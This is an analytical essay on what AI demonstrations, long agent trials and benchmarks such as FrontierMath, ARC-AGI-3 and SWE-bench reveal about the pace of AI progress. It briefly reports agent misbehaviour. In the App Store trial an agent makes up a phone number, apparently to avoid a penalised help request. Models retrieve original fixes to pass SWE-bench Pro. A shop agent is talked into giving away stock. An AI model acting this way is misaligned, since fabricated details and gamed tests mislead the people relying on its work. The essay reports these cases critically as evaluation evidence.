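Waymo calculates that over the 271.3 million miles, its cars had 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, or about 3 instead of 58. It puts the reduction in crashes with any injury at 82%. The company did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with a federal regulator, and it publishes the list so that others can repeat the work. The comparison has other weaknesses. For example, people don't report every crash, and the human figures leave out freeways.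 These problems probably don't explain a nearly twentyfold gap in serious-injury crashes, though they could matter for the smaller gaps.

Ridership also grew quickly. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reported 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, and projected that at this rate Waymo would "more than likely" reach a million by early 2026. According to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the company announced more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 2026. Extending the measured trend therefore also gave too early a date, but an error of up to a factor of two over several months is much smaller than the errors people made when predicting from single rides.

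Karpathy says that self-driving is "not even near done". He points to the cost and to the remote staff whom passengers don't see, though he admits that he doesn't know Waymo's operations in detail. Hubbard (2026) reports state regulator data on both points in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. In September 2026 Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, 50% more than a year before. Over the third quarter, its remote team helped stopped cars 161,824 times, about once every 200 miles, and 47.9% of the miles had no rider aboard. Kusano and colleagues describe the service as having no remote driver, so these helpers presumably guide the car rather than steer it, but both they and the empty miles add to the cost.

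In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways. The Bulgarian newspaper СЕГА, in *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), reports that three Waymo cars had driven into a construction zone, and that a day later another tried to get around police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended paid freeway rides in all its markets. The 1995 minivan had done well on long-distance highways, and keeping to a marked lane was close to solved by then, but thirty-one years later an unusual stretch of road could still stop the service.

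The mistake in 1995 and again in 2014 was to assume that handling ordinary miles was most of the work of building a driverless car. When Pomerleau's first forecast ran out in 2015, no driverless service was close to launching. His second forecast, which pointed to 2020 to 2025, was about right. By then, anyone who had concluded from the long delay that driverless cars would never come would have been wrong.

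### Devin, the "first AI software engineer"

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition launched Devin, an agent that writes, runs and corrects code, and called it the first AI software engineer. The label was in effect a forecast that people could give Devin a whole job, as they would an engineer, and get it back finished. One launch video showed Devin taking on a paid job from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The client wanted to run an existing program that finds road damage in photographs.

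A professional programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs went through that video in April. The client had asked for instructions to set up the program on a rented server, which Devin didn't deliver. Some of the errors Devin fixed on screen were in code it had written itself. The programmer did the job in about half an hour, while the timestamps in the video suggested that Devin had worked for hours.

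Cognition had also published Devin's results on a sample from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software. Devin solved 79 of 570 problems (13.9%) and failed on the other 86%. This was still a big improvement on the best earlier result without human help, which was about 2%.

Hamel Husain, Isaac Flath and Johno Whitaker of the research company Answer.AI then used Devin for a month and described the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Devin succeeded at 3 of 20 tasks and failed at 14, and the other 3 were inconclusive. In an early success, it moved data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet. On another task, it spent more than a day trying to do something that the hosting service didn't support. The testers' main complaint was that they couldn't predict which tasks would work, since tasks that looked like the early successes also failed.

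Three in 20 is 15%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 38%. The close match to Cognition's 13.9% is partly luck, because the tasks were different and Devin had since changed. But someone who relied on the benchmark score instead of the video would have had roughly the right expectations. The video misled people about how often Devin worked and how much of the job it had done.

Writing off coding agents because of Answer.AI's 14 failures would have been just as wrong, since that trial covered one product over one month. By 2026 agents had produced the App Store app (with some human help) and the prototype operating system described earlier. These projects differ too much from Answer.AI's tasks to calculate a rate of improvement, but they are clearly harder than copying a database into a spreadsheet. Calling an agent an "engineer" still overstates its ability, because even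 the best models fell short in Hong's trial on real work.

### A bet on a raven and a key

The fourth case began in spring 2022, when Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to get stained-glass designs out of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. It was good at style but bad at putting things where he wanted them. When a prompt described several objects, it would mix up which description belonged to which object. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, the ability to work out what a whole description means from its parts and how they fit together.

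Critics of deep learning, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, thought such mistakes came from a basic flaw that larger models of the same kind would not fix. Alexander expected larger models to fix it, and in June 2022 he bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image generators would get such prompts right by June 2025. They set five prompts in advance. One was a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Another asked for a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, in pixel art. A model would get ten tries at each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five, at least one picture was right in every detail.

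Fixing the prompts and the deadline made this a much better test than swapping screenshots, but the terms required little reliability. Suppose a model gets any one picture right with probability 10%, and its tries are independent. It then has a 65% chance of getting at least one correct picture in ten tries at a prompt, and a 77% chance of doing so for three or more of the five prompts, which would have won Alexander the bet.

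In September 2022, Alexander claimed too soon that he had won, in a post titled *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He based the claim on pictures from Google's Imagen, which wouldn't draw people, so the prompts used robots instead. Readers also disputed whether some of the pictures matched the descriptions, and Alexander withdrew the claim. The prompts had been set in advance, but people could still disagree about whether a picture was "right in every detail", and Alexander was judging his own bet.

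OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, two months before the deadline, and its pictures settled the bet. Alexander announced the result that July in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. The sceptics had mistaken what one model couldn't do in one year for a permanent limit. Alexander made a smaller mistake in the other direction by taking nearly correct pictures as proof that the problem was solved. Fully correct ones took another two and a half years. The result doesn't show how well image generators handle longer descriptions, or that they understand language in the sense Marcus had in mind.

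### Wrong mostly about the date

These cases suggest that a good demonstration is a better guide to what will happen than to when. None of the forecasts failed because the technology was impossible. Machine translation and driverless taxis arrived, coding agents now finish projects that Devin couldn't have, and image models eventually drew the raven with its key. But people expected too much too soon after the successful demonstrations, by half a century for translation, and too little after the failed pictures.

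However, four famous cases can't show how often demonstrations mislead, because promises that came true on schedule get little attention and most demonstrations that led nowhere are forgotten. The two newest cases resolved within a few years, but this doesn't show that demonstrations have become more reliable, because a demonstration from 2024 whose promise takes twenty years to fulfil can't yet appear on a list of known outcomes. To estimate how often demonstrations mislead, someone would have to take every AI demonstration that, say, one newspaper covered in a given year, write down what people predicted from each, and check all the predictions at a date fixed in advance.

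## Long real-world tasks given to AI agents since 2025

Since 2025, companies and researchers have given agents much longer jobs than the ones Devin struggled with, such as writing a web browser or running a shop. Kapoor and colleagues call such a trial an *open-world evaluation* when its organisers document it and judge it by closely reading what the agent did. They describe ten from February 2025 to March 2026, and argue that such trials can reveal abilities and failures that benchmarks miss.

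### Five loose criteria

An open-world evaluation typically takes place in a real setting, with live users or services. The task would take a person days or weeks. The evaluation includes only one or a few tasks, so that people can study each in detail. A person may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test. The evaluators rely mainly on logs of what the agent did instead of an average score. A trial doesn't have to meet all five criteria. For the C compiler described below, agents worked in a sandbox without internet access, but Kapoor and colleagues still count the trial because it was a single long task that people assessed by examining the result.

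They argue against relying on benchmarks alone because scores can be too high or too low. Scores can be too high because a task precise enough to mark automatically is also precise enough to train on. Harbor, a leading platform for testing agents, is also a platform for training them. Automatic marking also misses faults that matter in practice. For example, software maintainers would reject many solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench.

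Benchmark scores can understate what AI agents can do because a benchmark has to be cheap enough to run hundreds of times, which rules out large budgets and very long tasks. An agent may also fail for an incidental reason, such as a website that limits how often the agent can load a page. A person can remove such an obstacle in a single trial, but not in hundreds of tasks every time a new model comes out.

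Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the limitations of this approach. Most trials are run only once, which is too few to rank models because two runs with the same agent may differ more than runs with two different agents. Human help makes it hard to tell what the agent achieved by itself, and judging the result often takes an expert. The internet also changes, so an agent that repeats a task a year later may find someone else's solution or a description of the trial online.

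### An app for the App Store

Kapoor and colleagues started a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run such trials regularly. They chose app publishing for the first trial because many benchmarks already tested coding, but few tested the paperwork that comes after it. The app could be simple, and the hard part was obtaining the certificates that identify its maker, preparing screenshots, putting a privacy policy online, filling in Apple's questionnaires and dealing with Apple's reviewers.

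The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw harness, had full control of a virtual Mac and access to email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model fees. The team did two dry runs, which stopped before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. They told the agent that this was an evaluation and that avoidable requests for help would count against it, though it could hand a CAPTCHA to a human without penalty.

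The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People intervened five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a crash in OpenClaw. The fifth was avoidable, as the agent couldn't find login details the team had already given it. After a team member suggested reusing them, it found a stored key and continued.

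Its other error was inventing a phone number for Apple's reviewers. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their scoring rule may have encouraged this, since asking for the real number might have counted as an avoidable request. If so, the intervention count makes the agent look slightly better than it was, because it avoided one request by making up the phone number.

The trial cost about $991, of which $25 was spent on building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied, which the agent did every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's default of every thirty. Partway through, the agent began using subagents and shorter notes for these checks without being told to, and the cost fell from $35 an hour to $3.

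The $25 figure is more useful for judging the risk of spam, because a spammer would pay the setup cost once and could check for replies with an ordinary program that costs almost nothing to run. A person would still have to set up the developer account and approve each release, at least under Apple's current rules.

The standard for publishing the app was also fairly low. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, even though the app's sound switch does nothing and a screenshot in its App Store listing has obvious formatting errors. The trial therefore didn't test whether the agent could diagnose a rejection, fix the problem and resubmit.

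### A compiler and a browser

A compiler translates human-readable code into instructions a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini of Anthropic, describes how 16 agents running Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C in two weeks, for just under $20,000.

Each agent ran in an endless loop. It claimed a task by writing a small text file, worked on it, merged its changes with those of the other agents, and started again with a clean memory. No agent was in charge. This worked well while the agents had hundreds of separate failing tests to fix, but it stopped working when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

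The agents made progress again after Carlini used GCC, a long-established C compiler, to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and gave the rest to the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in the files the agents' compiler had handled, and repeating the process while giving it fewer files narrowed down the location. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

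The finished compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build a working Linux kernel for three families of processors. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites and can compile the video game Doom. Carlini also reports several faults. The compiler relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Its own assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy. Even with every optimisation switched on, it produces slower programs than GCC does with none. By the end, the model's new features and fixes often broke things that had worked, and Carlini could not solve this despite trying hard.

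The first complaint users filed on the project's page was that the compiler failed on "hello world", the tiny program that beginners write first.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had published a similar project in January 2026. Wilson Lin, who works there, coordinated hundreds of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for a week as they wrote a web browser from scratch. At first the agents worked as equals, and only two or three got much done until Lin organised them into a hierarchy. They produced over a million lines of code, at an estimated cost of $10,000 to $50,000. The browser could display simple websites, but users reported that it failed to build or hung on its welcome page.

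Some readers saw months of expert work done in days, while others saw software that no one should use. Kapoor and colleagues think readers disagreed because neither project's developers explained clearly enough what it was measuring. Both projects are strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time towards a well-defined goal, but much weaker evidence that they can make software that is ready for users.

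Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler software, leaned towards the first view. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he calls the project a milestone because an AI system kept all the parts of a large piece of engineering working together. In a post of the same name (2026), the programmer Simon Willison describes Lattner as generally impressed, and takes from the review that design matters more once AI does the implementation.

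I think the amount of work people did is a better argument for the sceptics than the failure on "hello world". The agents wrote the code without active supervision, but Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. When all 16 agents were stuck, he came up with the idea of mixing in GCC. The agents also had test suites that other programmers had written. These make a compiler an unusually good task for an agent, because it can check automatically and almost immediately whether each change helped. Benchmark tasks are easy to train on for the same reason, so success with a compiler may overstate what agents can do in work that is harder to check.

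Rewriting an existing program has this advantage too. An engineer at the internet company Cloudflare spent about $1,100 on agents that rebuilt most of Next.js, a popular toolkit for websites. The new version covered 94% of the original's programming interface, but Kapoor and colleagues note that later analyses found security problems and emphasized the agents' reliance on existing tests and infrastructure. The July 2026 port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the language Rust was also a rewrite. The old version of a program defines most of what the new one should do, so a successful port is little evidence that agents could have designed the program.

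### Two unpublished research questions

Research is a harder case because good answers often can't be checked automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tabular data no longer resembles the data it is suited to. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have found the answers online or seen them in training.

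For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw had six days, $3,000 in model fees and additional credit for experiments. An author of the original paper then graded the result on the six-point scale that conferences use. The personas paper got a 2 ("Reject") and the paper on tables got a 1 ("Strong Reject").

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in OpenClaw. Their early hypotheses resembled those of the human authors.

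They then gave up on good ideas too quickly. The personas agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and dismissed them all within fourteen hours, based on small experiments, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

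AI reviewers raised many of the same objections while the agents were still working. In fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response, and cited the one outside tool that gave a lenient review. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake and spent all $3,000 in just over two days. It used real-world data, whereas the Claude agent had mostly used artificial changes, but its experiments were again too small and it made no new contribution.

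The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. That could have biased them, but probably not enough to explain grades this low. Both papers also broke NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. A more serious problem is that the agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed. This may have pushed the tables agent towards its overconfident negative result.

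The choice of models and tasks limits the result further. Anthropic deliberately restricts what its best model, Fable 5, can do in frontier AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues could not test it. They also disclose that some members of the core team are known for thinking runaway self-improvement is unlikely to be imminent.

The trial is good evidence that two capable agents of mid-2026 could not do this kind of research without help. Forecasts of AI speeding up its own development also depend on how much of AI research is of this kind. If most progress comes from improving a known score by trial and error, agents could speed it up a great deal even if they couldn't write an acceptable NeurIPS paper. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research.

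### Repeating a demonstration

A demonstration can become a series if someone repeats it with later models. Carlini gave the compiler project to the whole Claude 4 series. The earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. This comparison is much more informative than the Linux result alone, because it shows that the ability to produce a compiler that handles a large real project appeared between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. But Carlini was also testing a new way to run agents in teams and improved the tests as he went, so some of the gain may have come from the harness. He also doesn't say how many times he ran each model.

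Anthropic's shop experiment, Project Vend, has changed even more between phases. In the first phase, from June 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet manage a small shop in Anthropic's office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, and lost a lot of money through poor planning, made-up facts and excessive discounts. In the second phase, newer models ran shops in several places and made a profit each week, though Wall Street Journal staff still talked the agent into giving away its stock. In the third phase, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and let it hire people.

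The agents clearly got better at running a shop between the first two phases. But the models and locations changed at the same time, and by the third phase the job had changed too. Profit is also an awkward measure of ability, because it depends on rent, customers and local competition. If Luna's shop loses money, that won't show that the newer agent is worse than the one that made a profit in an office.

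A fixed prompt avoids most of these changes. Simon Willison asks new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, an image format written in code. The prompt takes seconds to run and anyone can compare the drawings side by side, but it is hard to measure how much better one is than another. A single drawing may also be unusually good or bad by chance. The prompt is famous enough that a developer could train a model on it, so a better pelican doesn't necessarily mean a better model. Having people rank several drawings from each model, without knowing which model made which, would reduce the effect of chance but not the effect of training on the prompt.

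The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports on a more demanding test, a simulated network exercise with 32 steps. Its reporting is also more useful because it states how many attempts completed the exercise. One published result was 3 out of 10, and a later one was 6 out of 10.

The increase from three completions to six suggests improvement but doesn't establish it. The exact 95% confidence intervals for the success rate are 7% to 65% for the earlier result and 26% to 88% for the later one. If the true success rate had been 45% both times, a gap of three or more would still occur in about one comparison in four. An increase from no completions to several would be stronger evidence, as would a record of how many of the 32 steps each failed attempt completed.

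### Early warning without a rate

The best argument for these trials is that they can reveal new abilities after the strongest models score near the top of the available benchmarks. Anthropic wrote that its Mythos Preview model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". A new benchmark can take months to build, whereas one person with a budget can set an agent a harder task immediately. Trials can also give a specific institution something to act on. For example, Apple could do more with the news that an agent had got an app through its review than with another rise in a coding score.

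They have surprised people who follow the field closely. Carlini, who ran the compiler project, had not expected anything like it to be possible so early in 2026. Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for predictions before sharing any results, which is a better test of whether experts learn something new from a trial. Nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve, but this did not happen. The median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30%. The trial should therefore have raised these experts' opinion of agents as engineers and slightly lowered their opinion of agents as researchers.

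But a warning is hard to plan around without knowing how early it is, and a single trial measures capability at only one point in time. The 1995 minivan also succeeded under favourable conditions, but driverless taxis took another 25 years to arrive.

Comparing different trials by date can give a misleading measure of progress, because the trials may test different abilities. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet began playing the video game Pokémon Red in public and got stuck in one cave for about 80 hours, although most children finish the whole game in around 25. A year later, Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler. Some of the difference is surely progress, but some comes from the switch from a visual task to a text-based one. The game required the model to find its way around by sight, and agents have been much worse at visual tasks than at text. In another trial that Kapoor and colleagues describe,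 the visual computer tasks that agents could manage were 40 to 100 times shorter than the text-based ones.

Cost is not a reliable measure of a task's difficulty. Kapoor and colleagues found that it varied enormously between trials and had no clear relationship to how hard the task was.

Repeating one task often enough to measure a change would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 42 attempts with each of two models, or 84 in total. That would cost about $1.7 million for the compiler. The app trial would cost $84,000 at its original price, or about $2,100 for building and submitting alone, but Apple's reviewers would have to deal with 84 apps made only for the test.

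Knowing that models learned to compile Linux between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 dates the change on only one task. To estimate how fast models are improving, a forecaster also needs to know when they later learned a harder task and how much harder it was.

### What a usable report states

Readers need to know how many attempts there were, including those the organisers don't regard as part of the trial. Kirgis and colleagues count five runs: two pilots, the two main runs and the repeat with a different model. They say that the pilots, which used Opus 4.8 without its extended reasoning, were too poor to send to the authors for grading. Without that information, readers might have underestimated how much the results depended on the model's settings. The report should also include the failures of earlier models and any tasks that the organisers tried and dropped.

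The organisers should break down costs by stage. "About $1,000" for publishing an app is accurate, but it would mislead anyone estimating the cost of the next one. They should also include the cost of their own time, which can exceed the model fees for a small task.

Reports should record the human help given before a run as well as during it. Most cover only what people did while the agent was working, if they mention human help at all. In the compiler project, the most important help was the design of the tests. For the research trial, Kirgis and colleagues list a repair to the harness, an extra day after the agents had submitted weak drafts, and a request to rewrite papers that were close to unreadable. Because they disclosed the extra day, readers who think it was too generous can take it into account.

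Logs let outsiders check the rest, though reading them is becoming a research problem. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that evaluators now use other agents to search the logs, and that those agents need evaluating too. Organisers also have to check the logs before publishing them. In one of the research runs, the agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in the project's files.

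## Benchmarks: the same test repeated on successive models

Few people will ever pay to repeat the C compiler project dozens of times. Benchmarks are cheaper to repeat because their tasks are smaller and a program usually marks the answers. Benchmark scores are also reported out of a known total, so readers can see how many tasks a model failed. Because the tasks and the scoring rule are fixed and every model has a release date, a series of scores can show how fast models are improving. This works only if the rest of the test also stays the same, and in all three records below, some other part of it changed.

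### How a tester produces a score

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote to test AI, and Tier 4 is its most difficult part. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model receives a problem and may reason about it and run Python code. It submits its answer as a short program that returns a number or another mathematical object. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero. The model can use at most a million tokens, and once it reaches 660,000 it must answer in its next message.

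A benchmark score depends on the tasks, the harness, the budget, the number of attempts and the grader, as well as the model. On Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, for example, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. It scored 13% on each run, and 17% if a problem counted as solved when either run got it right.

Two scores form a trend only if the tasks, grader and number of attempts stay the same, or if the tester reruns the older models after each change. The harness and budget are harder to decide on, because newer models can make use of tools and long budgets that older ones couldn't. A tester can hold both fixed to isolate the improvement in the model. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, does this by using one setup for all models. A tester can also give each model the best harness available at the time, which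 measures the progress of models and harnesses together. Both approaches are legitimate, but their scores can't be combined into one trend.

The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows that the way a benchmark is run and graded can change within months. In November 2025 Epoch raised the token budget tenfold because models kept running out of tokens, and reran a selection of strong recent models. In January 2026 it found that its grader had been rejecting correct answers to one problem. Server errors can also lower scores. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4 in July 2025, but eight of its 48 attempts hit network errors or timeouts, which Epoch generally marked wrong. If Grok 4 had solved all eight, it would have scored 19%.

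### FrontierMath and its corrected problems

When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best models solved about 5% of its problems. The record rose to 13% with GPT-5 Pro and 19% with Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 98%, according to OpenAI's figures in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Two of the 43 problems are public and don't normally count, so the 98% is presumably 40 out of 41, or 97.6%.

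The problems changed between those dates. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch released the corrected version on 12 June, with twelve Tier 4 problems fixed and seven removed, so 19 of the original 50 had been faulty.

*FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the old version of Tier 4 and 72.5% on the corrected version. Because the model was the same, a chart that joined the old scores to the new ones would show a jump in June 2026 that came mostly from the corrections.

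The faulty problems may not explain the whole jump. GPT-5.5's old score corresponds to 17 correct answers. If those all came from the 30 or so sound problems, the model solved about 57% of them, still well short of 72.5%. The rest of the jump could be due to chance (the new score has a margin of about seven points), a difference between the two runs, or corrected problems that were easier than average.

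The old version was still useful for comparing models, because their ranking stayed broadly the same after the correction, but it was a much worse measure of what they could do. Even without the jump, scores rose quickly. The record went from about 5% to at least 38% on the old problems, and on the new ones from 88% for Claude Fable 5 in June to 98% for Astra in September. Properly linking the scores from the two versions requires several models tested on both.

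### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, released by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline, so 50% doesn't mean that a model finished half the games. People can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public ones.

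When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored about 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

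| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none than with the Standard harness and effort set to maximum. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

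OpenAI had drawn attention to the problem in July with *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), in which Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders blamed GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% on the harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and, once the history grew past 175,000 characters, dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of harness.

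Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the two figures came from different harnesses and that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol. The other 37 points of the apparent gain came from the change of harness.

OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so Astra's 99.9% is probably the better guide to what its customers get, but it can't extend a series that began on the Standard harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% in results released on 4 December, so the adapter series can't rise any further. In the foundation's separate competition, whose winning entries are open source and can run offline, the best ARC-AGI-3 score was 72.56%.

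### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench, on which Devin scored 13.9% in 2024, gives a model an open-source program as it was before a particular bug fix, along with a description of the problem. The model has to change the code to fix the problem, without seeing the tests used to grade its changes. Some of these tests fail until the bug is fixed, while others check that everything else still works, and the model has to pass them all. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

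After large early gains, the record on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. To find out whether models' progress had really slowed, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In one task, the tests required a function with a specific name that the description never mentioned. In another, the tests covered three bugs, only one of which was in the description.

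The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If nobody can solve them fairly, the highest fair score is about 84%, and a model at 80.9% has nearly reached it. Much of the apparent slowdown may therefore have occurred because few solvable tasks were left.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks in several programming languages. The record on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. A separate audit of the whole set, described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

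A score of 80.3% is hard to reconcile with those audits. It means about 587 passes, but by OpenAI's lower count only 531 tasks were sound, so at least 56 passes were on broken tasks. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little, but the agents put only about 30 tasks in that group. Other passes therefore probably came from lucky guesses about what the tests required or from knowledge of the original fix.

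Models could also look up the fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Hyrax (2026) describes an experiment in which Cursor found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes involved retrieving the fix. When Cursor blocked access to the history and restricted the internet, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score fell by much less than 63%, so the model could apparently have solved most of those tasks without retrieving the fix. Cursor sells a competing model, but it reported a similar drop for that one.

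The flaws make SWE-bench Pro a poor measure of absolute ability, but they probably don't explain most of the rise in scores. Even with lookups restricted, Opus 4.8 scored about three times as high as the first record.

### Scores near zero and near the maximum

Equal improvements in a model don't produce equal improvements in its score. If each new model doubles the previous model's odds of solving a task, a score of 50% becomes 67%, but 1% becomes only 2%, and 98% becomes 99%. Testers call this compression a floor effect at the bottom of the scale and a ceiling effect at the top.

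Flat scores on a saturated test are therefore no evidence of a plateau. The record on Tier 4 would have stayed at 40 or 41 out of 41 after September 2026 whether progress in mathematics had stopped or models had become far better at it. A test with broken tasks has the same problem, but its scores go flat well below 100%, where a reader is more likely to mistake the ceiling for a slowdown.

Low benchmark scores are a poor guide to lasting limits. The record score on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even once they could finish the games.

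Repeated attempts can make a limit look firmer than it is. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* combined many runs on the easier tiers. GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once in 32 runs, but only one of those problems had not been solved in any other run. This suggested that more attempts by the same models wouldn't help much. By June 2026, however, Fable 5 scored about 87% on the corrected version of those tiers. Flaws in the test probably caused part of the earlier limit, since Epoch had by then corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems.

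### Leaked answers, practice and selective reporting

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is a particular risk for SWE-bench because the original fixes are public. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task in SWE-bench Verified. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, it recalled that a parameter required by the tests but not by the description had appeared around version 4.1 of the software.

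Keeping some questions secret lets testers check whether leaked answers raised a model's score. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, with their solutions, while Epoch kept the other 20 secret. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those only Epoch had. Leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern, though Epoch doesn't treat the difference as significant with so few problems.

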